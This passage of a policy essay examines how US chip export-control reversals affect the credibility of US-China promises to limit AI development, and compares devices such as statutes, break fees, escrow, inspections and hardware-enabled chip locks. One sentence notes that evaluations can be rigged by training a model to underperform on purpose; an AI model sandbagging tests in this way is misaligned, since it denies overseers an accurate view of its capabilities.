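The argument that chip reversals make limits on AI development harder to believe is based on how Washington makes decisions. If the executive branch can drop a chip policy within weeks with few consequences, a Chinese negotiator may expect it to treat a cap on training runs the same way. The chip reversals also show that American policy tends to shift under pressures such as lost sales, a shortage of materials and a public scandal. A limit on AI development would create far stronger commercial pressure than the H20 ban did, because it would restrict American companies' most valuable products.

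American statements about limiting AI have also been inconsistent. In September Trump wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and eight weeks later he favoured minimum guardrails. That change is more relevant to a Chinese official judging an American promise on AI than anything that happened to Samsung's factories.

Trump discarded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, but if Bessent's account is right, he has extended Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered human control of nuclear weapons, to other military decisions. This continuity fits Downs and Jones's view that states have separate reputations for separate kinds of promise. However, this promise was easy to make, since neither president gave up a weapon or a chip for it.

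The reversals show that American controls are open to negotiation, which some would say helps. This is a good argument about promises to lift controls, but a much weaker one about promises to limit AI development. A rival facing a permanent embargo has little reason to discuss limits on its own AI, while one that has seen controls lifted twice in exchange for minerals has reason to keep talking. But Beijing would want Washington to be flexible before an agreement and inflexible afterwards. If China thought the United States would trade away its own cap on training runs for better terms on something else, it would have little reason to accept a matching cap.

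A stronger reply is that agreements between rivals have never depended much on a good reputation. Coe and Vaynman's condition for arms control does not include past conduct, and the United States and Russia extended New START even after the INF Treaty collapsed. If both governments feared losing control of advanced AI, and each could see what was happening in the other's large data centres, they might accept limits while distrusting each other on everything else.

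Shared fear is not yet strong enough to produce such a deal. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on its most dangerous risks. Inspectors also cannot predict an open withdrawal, so a record of open reversals leaves a risk they cannot remove, even if that risk is a smaller obstacle than having no inspectors.

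The chip reversals probably do the most harm to a deal that trades chips for AI limits, because they bear directly on whether the US would ease chip controls once the other country complied. They should do less harm to an agreement in which both countries limit AI development and either can resume if the other quits, since each side is protected by its ability to resume quickly. Under that agreement, a sudden American exit would hurt the other country most if it had fallen behind by complying.

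### A tighter rule and a summit in the same week

In November 2026, BIS filed the remote-access rule, a large chip reversal, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen to discuss AI, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. According to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026), US officials had said that Trump would not raise Nvidia's troubles with Xi and that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement.

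According to Ng, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and again called for coordination on AI safety. This is evidence against the strongest claim about lost trust, that the rule convinced Beijing American promises were worthless, because Xi might then have been expected to cancel the meeting or avoid the subject of AI. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that Beijing had grown wary of American promises, because Xi risked almost nothing by agreeing to principles that nobody had defined. A wary government might well have kept talking and put little in writing, as Beijing did.

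Events did not much support the idea that controls are negotiable either. The presidents made no breakthrough on chips, and Bessent spoke of the restriction on remote access as settled. But the earlier bargains over chip controls took five or six weeks, and by 5 December fewer than three weeks had passed since BIS filed the new rule.

The argument from mutual fear fits the week's events best. Trump said that he and Xi shared a strong interest in superintelligence, and Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". But that argument also relies on monitoring, and the presidents did not agree to any. The meeting showed that two governments that distrust each other can talk about AI in the same week as a new chip control, but not that both could accept a limit on AI.

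One sequence of events cannot settle the question. China was hosting that week's Asia-Pacific summit and had its own reasons to want a friendly meeting, including tariffs and Taiwan. Nobody can know what Xi would have offered if BIS had waited. The September summit came after months without a new chip rule and produced an incident channel that both governments announced, whereas the November meeting produced understandings, most of which only the Americans described. The new rule could explain that difference, but so could the time available, since Xi's visit to Washington lasted three days and the meeting in Shenzhen lasted an hour.

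## Which designs make a compute commitment harder to reverse?

Nothing protects the understandings from the Shenzhen summit against reversal. A government that wants others to believe a promise can put it in a legal form that takes longer to change, agree to pay if it reverses course, or hand over something its partner can keep. In the earlier learning model, such a measure helps if it raises the partner's estimate that the promise will hold or reduces what the partner loses if the promise is broken.

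### Rules, agreements, laws and treaties

BIS rules are the quickest to change of the legal instruments that govern chips. President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, and the BIS rule took effect on 15 January 2026.

A rule made that quickly may also have a weak legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it debatable whether the president could lawfully impose the 25% tariff that came with those sales, and whether the tariff breaks the ban on charging for export licences. No court appears to have interpreted that ban. A lawsuit could therefore end an arrangement that a partner relies on, even if the administration wanted to keep it.

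| Legal form | Who can make it | Who can undo it | Time needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Days to weeks |
| Executive agreement | President | Any later president | None, unless the agreement requires notice |
| Statute | Majority in both houses and the president | The same, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Usually months or years |
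| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president | The notice period, often six months |

A president can leave a treaty much more easily than make one. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. Senate approval therefore shows that a promise had broad support at the time of the vote, but does little to prevent a later exit.

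Congress can try to close that gap by passing a law that limits withdrawal. A law of December 2023 bars the president from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar clause would suit a promise of restraint made to China, because the promise has to outlast the president who makes it. The clause would leave the United States less free to respond to cheating, and a president might still argue in court that the Constitution leaves treaty exits to the executive.

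A president can also decline to enforce a statute. In 2024, Congress passed a law banning TikTok in the United States from January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. President Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the law while he negotiated a sale, and TikTok kept operating throughout 2025.

### What Congress may put into law

Three bills would move parts of chip policy from executive discretion into statute. The House had included them in its final version of the annual defence bill by 9 December 2026, and Congress was on track to pass that bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

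The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reports that in January a House committee had approved a ban of at least two years. For other advanced chips, Congress would get 30 days to block a licence. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) compares this to the procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

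The arms-sale procedure is weaker than it sounds because, to block a licence, Congress would have to enact a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 Congress passed three such resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025), a stricter draft released in August 2025 by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, would have barred each sale unless Congress enacted a resolution approving it. A divided Congress would therefore stop a sale under that draft but not under the OVERWATCH Act.

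Of the other two bills, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls.

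A statutory ban best suits promises of joint export controls. Dutch officials who watched Washington license the H20 and H200 would know that no president could lawfully license Blackwells for China on the same terms, at least until the ban's minimum term ended, which would be July 2028 if the ban began in January 2027. But the MATCH Act makes demands of the Netherlands and Japan and offers them little in return, so they may cooperate without trusting Washington any more than before.

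Writing controls into law makes a promise to lift them harder to keep. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, passed in 1974, denied normal tariff treatment to communist countries that restricted emigration. Russia allowed its citizens to leave after the Soviet collapse, yet Congress kept the law in force for Russia until December 2012. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that Congress would promptly repeal a chip ban after China had accepted a limit on AI.

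Buyers such as Malaysia gain less from the bills. The Senate version of April 2026 would speed up exports to allies by trusted US companies, according to FDD Action, but faster licensing does not guarantee supply. The House version, as introduced in December 2025, would also have ended existing export authorisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology*. It would have imposed a temporary blanket denial until the administration submitted a new strategy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. The House bill would therefore have reduced presidential discretion, but it would also have made a large policy reversal at the start.

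Congress has also changed its position. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. A year later lawmakers added three stricter bills after the Megaspeed scandal and a hearing with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The bills had been in preparation for months, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's objections to them in July. Still, a law passed during a scandal may have fewer defenders once the scandal fades.

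### Protecting contracts already signed

Congress has previously tried to stop presidents from cancelling exports that companies had already agreed to supply. In *Public Law 96-72* (1979), it found that uncertainty about export control policy could "curtail the efforts of American business". President Carter imposed his grain embargo within months. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop American companies' foreign subsidiaries and licensees from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, which disrupted contracts they had already signed in Europe.

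Exporters then campaigned for "contract sanctity", a rule that new controls should not affect existing contracts. Representative Howard Berman objected that the rule would deprive the government of trade sanctions. Czinkota and Marciel (1984) replied in *Trade Sanctions vs. Contract Sanctity* that such sanctions had rarely worked.

The U.S. Congress' *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985* (1985) protected exporters' existing contracts. A president could interrupt them only by certifying that a "breach of the peace" directly threatened US strategic interests and that stopping the contracts would help to remedy it. The National Security Council's *Criteria -- Political Controls* (1987) describes limiting the president's power as a principal aim of the Act's provisions on foreign policy controls.

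The protection had a large gap because the limits applied only to controls under that Act, as a White House counsel's memo in the Reagan Library pointed out. In January 1986 Reagan used a separate emergency powers law to ban most trade with Libya, including work on existing contracts. The clause also covered controls imposed for foreign policy reasons but not those imposed for national security, which is how Washington justifies most chip controls. Congress did not keep the general protection when it replaced the old export control statute in 2018.

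The current rules still give some older contracts limited protection. For some goods related to chemical and biological weapons, exporters with old enough contracts can have BIS consider their applications case by case or under an earlier policy, according to *Supplement No. 1 to Part 742*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Under a companion supplement on terrorism controls, also reproduced by CustomsMobile, BIS decides which cut-off date applies after it receives the application, so an exporter can't be sure of protection when it signs the contract.

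American farmers kept a stronger form of contract protection. FindLaw's *Contract sanctity and producer embargo protection* quotes a statute declaring that an embargo should not cancel existing farm export contracts. A separate provision, reproduced on CustomsMobile, bars the president from stopping farm exports if the parties signed the contract before he announced the restriction and it requires delivery within 270 days of the suspension. In the *Selective Agricultural Embargoes Act of 1999*, the House considered extending the same protection to fertiliser. But the farm protection lapses during a national emergency, and the US usually has dozens of declared emergencies in force at once.

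A 270-day rule for chips would suit supply promises. It would cover a buyer's current order but not the replacements its data centre will need five years later. It would also create a security risk, because a company that feared new controls could sign large contracts early, and BIS would then have to allow shipments to a customer it had come to suspect. An exception for proven diversion would help, as long as someone other than BIS judged the proof.

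### Exits with a price

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that an agreement can last longer if it lets governments break it occasionally. Leaders sign trade agreements without knowing how much pressure they will later face at home. Under a rigid agreement, a leader facing extreme pressure violates the terms, and cooperation may collapse. An escape clause allows the leader to suspend the agreement for a time, accept a penalty and then return. The penalty has to be high enough to discourage casual use but low enough that leaders prefer it to leaving the agreement.

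Suppose a supplier comes under severe pressure to cut off a partner in 20% of years. If any such episode ends the agreement, the agreement has a 33% chance of lasting five years. But if three-quarters of these episodes pass within a year, and the supplier can suspend deliveries, compensate the partner and then resume, the agreement ends in only 5% of years. Its chance of lasting five years rises to 77%, just above the 75% that the Malaysian buyer needed in the earlier example. This assumes that the payments cover the buyer's losses during each suspension.

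Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties That Bind*, makes a related case for expiry dates. States that don't yet know how an agreement will divide the gains may refuse to sign a permanent one but accept a fixed term and renegotiate once they have learned more. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Governments know even less about how advanced AI will distribute power, so a restraint promise may have to begin with a short term.

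One objection to exit clauses is that governments will use them if doing so is easy. World Trade Organization rules can spare a country from retaliation for up to three years when it restricts a surge of imports. The United States imposed steel tariffs under those rules in March 2002. It removed them in December 2003, after the WTO had ruled against them and the European Union had prepared retaliatory tariffs. This supports Rosendorff and Milner's condition about price, because the United States kept the tariffs while they cost it little and removed them when retaliation was about to make them expensive.

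A **break fee** is the simplest way to set a price. Take a buyer that gains 2 from a kept promise, loses 6 from a reversal and puts the chance of a kept promise at 0.67, or two in three. Let f be the compensation it receives after a reversal. Relying on the promise is worthwhile if

⅔ × 2 ≥ ⅓ × (6 − f), so f ≥ 2.

A fee of 2 lowers the buyer's loss to 4, which is just low enough for the buyer to rely on the supplier. In the earlier example, Washington gained 1 by adding conditions after Malaysia had built its data centres. A fee of 2 would also turn that gain into a loss of 1. If a smuggling network made a reversal worth 5 to Washington, Washington would still pay the fee and reverse, but the fee would reduce Malaysia's loss.

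One objection to an exit fee is that officials may treat it as permission to leave. If they do, and the chance of the promise being kept falls to 0.5, the buyer needs compensation of 4 instead of 2.

A reversal fee is also believable only if the money is guaranteed. A US agency generally can't promise funds that Congress has not appropriated, so the fee needs money set aside in advance or a binding contract. A contract that makes the government bear the risk of its own rule changes has some precedent. In the 1980s, US regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them use favourable accounting rules. Congress changed those rules in 1989, and the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the government could do so but had to pay damages. A chip buyer would need equally explicit terms, including a definition of reversal, because any disagreement over what counts as one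 would become a dispute over money.

**Notice periods and protection for existing installations** reduce the loss without any payment. With six months' notice, a data-centre owner can finish an order, find other customers or delay construction, but the supplier worries that its rival will use that time to stockpile. Protection for existing installations lets owners keep running the chips they already have, which prevents the worst losses but leaves the next replacement uncertain. It is also hard to reconcile with controls on use, such as the remote-access rule of November 2026. A government could quietly undo the protection by refusing licences for spare parts.

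### Deposits, stockpiles and exchange in stages

When one side of a relief promise has to act first, a third party can hold the other side's payment in escrow and release it only once the first side has done what it agreed to.

The United States and Iran used escrow in January 1981 to end the hostage crisis. Washington moved about US$8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. When Algeria confirmed that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money as agreed. The two governments distrusted each other, but each trusted Algeria to carry out a simple instruction. Part of the money went into another account to pay American claims against Iran. Iran had promised to replenish that account but later let the balance fall below the agreed minimum.

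A later case shows how a powerful government can undo such an arrangement. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States let US$6 billion of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to Qatar for humanitarian purchases. After Hamas attacked Israel the following month, Washington and Qatar agreed to stop Iran from using the money. Qatar had too much to lose by refusing the United States. A deposit for an AI agreement would need a holder that neither government could easily threaten, and few banks can ignore US sanctions. Patell and Guest list escrow among their more speculative ways to demonstrate restraint. These might work better than existing measures, but they depend partly on technologies that nobody has built.

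Chips make a poor deposit because they lose value quickly. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails for political reasons. But if chips lose 30% of their value each year, as in the earlier example, a similar reserve of chips worth 100 today would be worth 49 in two years. A host country could instead hold a guaranteed right to computing time in another country's data centre, but that other country could cut off its access.

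Dividing an exchange into stages reduces the deposit needed to deter cheating. Suppose two governments exchange concessions in a single stage, and each values its own concession at 40 and the other's at 60. Each gains 20 if both follow through, but a government that takes the other's concession and withholds its own gains 60. A deposit would have to be worth at least 40 to remove that temptation.

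If the governments exchange in ten equal steps, one that cheats on the first step gains 6 but gives up the 20 it would have earned from all ten. Cheating is worthwhile only in the last two steps, and a deposit of 4 is enough to prevent it there. Without a deposit, a government that expects cheating at the end has a reason to cheat a little earlier, and the plan may collapse.

Exchanging concessions in stages requires concessions that governments can divide, such as chip licences or mineral shipments. It works less well for an AI limit if a single training run could shift the balance of power. Stages also take time, and an election can interrupt them.

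Some governments seek protection through shared ownership. If an American company owns half of a data centre in Johor, a new licence requirement also hurts an American shareholder, who can lobby against it. The November 2026 rule already favours operators with a US parent. However, Malaysia has less control over its own infrastructure under this arrangement, and Washington can still order an American owner to stop serving particular customers.

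Iran tried something similar with enriched uranium in the 1970s, when it took an indirect 10% stake in the French-led company Eurodif and lent US$1 billion for the plant. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its nuclear orders. It later asked for uranium but never received any. France settled the dispute in 1991 by agreeing to repay the loan, so the investment gave Iran a claim to money but no fuel.

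Automatic penalties remove the need for a new decision to punish a breach. They still depend on an agreed way to establish a breach and on institutions that keep working afterwards, as the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran showed. A chip agreement could, for example, release a deposit to the buyer if an arbitrator found that the supplier had withheld licences without cause, although the supplier could still refuse to recognise the arbitrator.

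### Locks inside the chip

The designs so far all rely on a person or institution to enforce the commitment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chips do part of the enforcement. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the design, called flexHEG.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor". All data to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about the chip's use with a secret key. By combining statements from thousands of chips, a developer could prove that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the key and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

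The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. It might block its own use in a training run above a certain size, or in one the developer had no valid licence for. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states could control the rules. To make sure every chip had the latest version of the rules, the processor could stop the chip from working unless it received an update every three months or so.

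Chips with hardware locks are best suited to promises of restraint, because leaving the agreement can set a country back years. Suppose a country has a million locked chips and can make 200,000 unlocked ones a year. If it withdraws and breaks the locks, it may destroy the chips and need five years to replace them. The locks would delay what the country could do next, whereas an inspector could only report the withdrawal. The delay disappears if the country has hidden unlocked chips or can build them quickly, so the method also needs tight control of chip production.

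Petrie and colleagues suggest a new kind of supply promise, in which a leading AI developer would install its model on locked chips in another country. That country would have private, irrevocable access to the model but could not copy or alter it. It would be less exposed to later policy changes, although the model would gradually become outdated.

None of this is ready, though Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible. They expect early versions to be less secure and have simpler rules. The enclosure would have to resist attack by a government that has physical possession of the chip and years to work on it. When they wrote in April 2025, comparable security features on AI chips did not support work spread across several chips, which is how developers train large models. Researchers also have not yet found tests that a developer cannot rig by training its model to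 underperform.

### Who holds the key?

A buyer may see a mechanism that enforces commitments as a way to shut down its data centre. Under the flexHEG design, nobody could trigger the enclosure's self-destruction remotely. But whoever issues the regular updates would have much the same power, because withholding an update could switch off chips that the buyer installed years ago.

China raised this fear in 2025 over a much simpler chip. On 31 July, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and provide documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, and a few days later it argued publicly that kill switches would help hackers.

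The concern about a backdoor was reasonable, even though the regulator published no proof of one and Beijing had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of the H20. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight verification proposals, four of which include kill switches. A government that has just watched Washington ban and then license the same chip would be unwise to give Washington a kill switch as well.

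Shared control might reduce the problem. If five states controlled the updates and any three could approve one, Washington could not block an update alone, though any two states could if approval required four. The buyer would also want a default that kept existing chips running during a deadlock, at least for agreed uses such as hospitals and banks. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules. Such a default would weaken enforcement, because a state that broke the agreement could keep those workloads running too. Shared control over installed chips also would not oblige anyone to sell the next generation.

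### What inspectors can check

Verification can begin without new hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals that combine chip tracking, inspectors, cameras, power-use measurements, and checks that rerun parts of a declared training run. The researchers divide verification into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones.

They consider monitoring known data centres technically feasible, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site if other checks leave doubts. Tracking new chips is also feasible for now, because TSMC does most of the advanced packaging and only three firms make high-bandwidth memory. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which would be most of a negotiating government's concerns.

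Enforcement is expected to fail first at finding hidden chips. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but the threshold in BIS's remote-access rule is equivalent to only about 760 H100s. Using satellite images, permits and company documents, the research group Epoch AI located the sites of 15% of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It could match 15.7 million of them to an owner, leaving about 4.5 million unmatched. Epoch looked only for large sites and had no power to demand records, so an official inspectorate should do better.

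Nvidia has already begun tracking the chips it makes. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The system covers more than 100,000 chips and supplies records for BIS audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). It estimates a chip's location partly from how long signals take to travel (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

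Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. A check with that margin of error could not distinguish Johor Bahru from central Singapore, but it could show that a chip had gone to Shanghai. A foreign government might also hesitate to accept evidence that only an American company collects and only an American agency audits.

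Better tracking would make some supply promises easier to keep. If Malaysia could prove that its chips had stayed where they should, Washington would have one less good reason to cut off supply, though it could still do so without a good reason. Inspectors cannot stop a country from openly and lawfully leaving an agreement, but they can provide a reliable count of its chips on the day it leaves, so the other side knows how far behind it is and how fast it must respond.

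The devices therefore work best together, with inspections to detect cheating and a deposit, fee or lock to discourage open withdrawal. The table shows which promise each one suits best.

| Device | Promise it suits best | Main cost | How a determined government could still undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Joint control | Makes later relief harder to offer | Repeal it or decline to enforce it |
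| Treaty with a legal limit on exit | Restraint | Needs two-thirds of the Senate and slows a response to cheating | Challenge the limit in court |
| Contract protection | Supply | Protects suspicious orders too | Use emergency powers |
| Escape clause or expiry date | Joint control, restraint | Invites use and shortens planning | Suspend repeatedly or refuse to renew |
| Break fee | Supply | Money set aside in advance | Pay and leave, or dispute the claim |
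| Notice and protection for existing installations | Supply | Gives evaders time | Refuse spare parts and replacements |
| Escrow with an automatic penalty | Relief | Needs a holder both sides trust | Put pressure on the holder |
| Staged exchange | Relief | Slow delivery | Stop after receiving most of the benefit |
| Shared ownership | Supply | Less control for the host country | Order its own companies to withdraw |
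| Inspections and chip tracking | Restraint, joint control | Exposes secrets and misses small sites | Withdraw openly |
| Hardware locks under shared control | Restraint | Years of development and a new risk of cut-off | Build or hide chips without locks |
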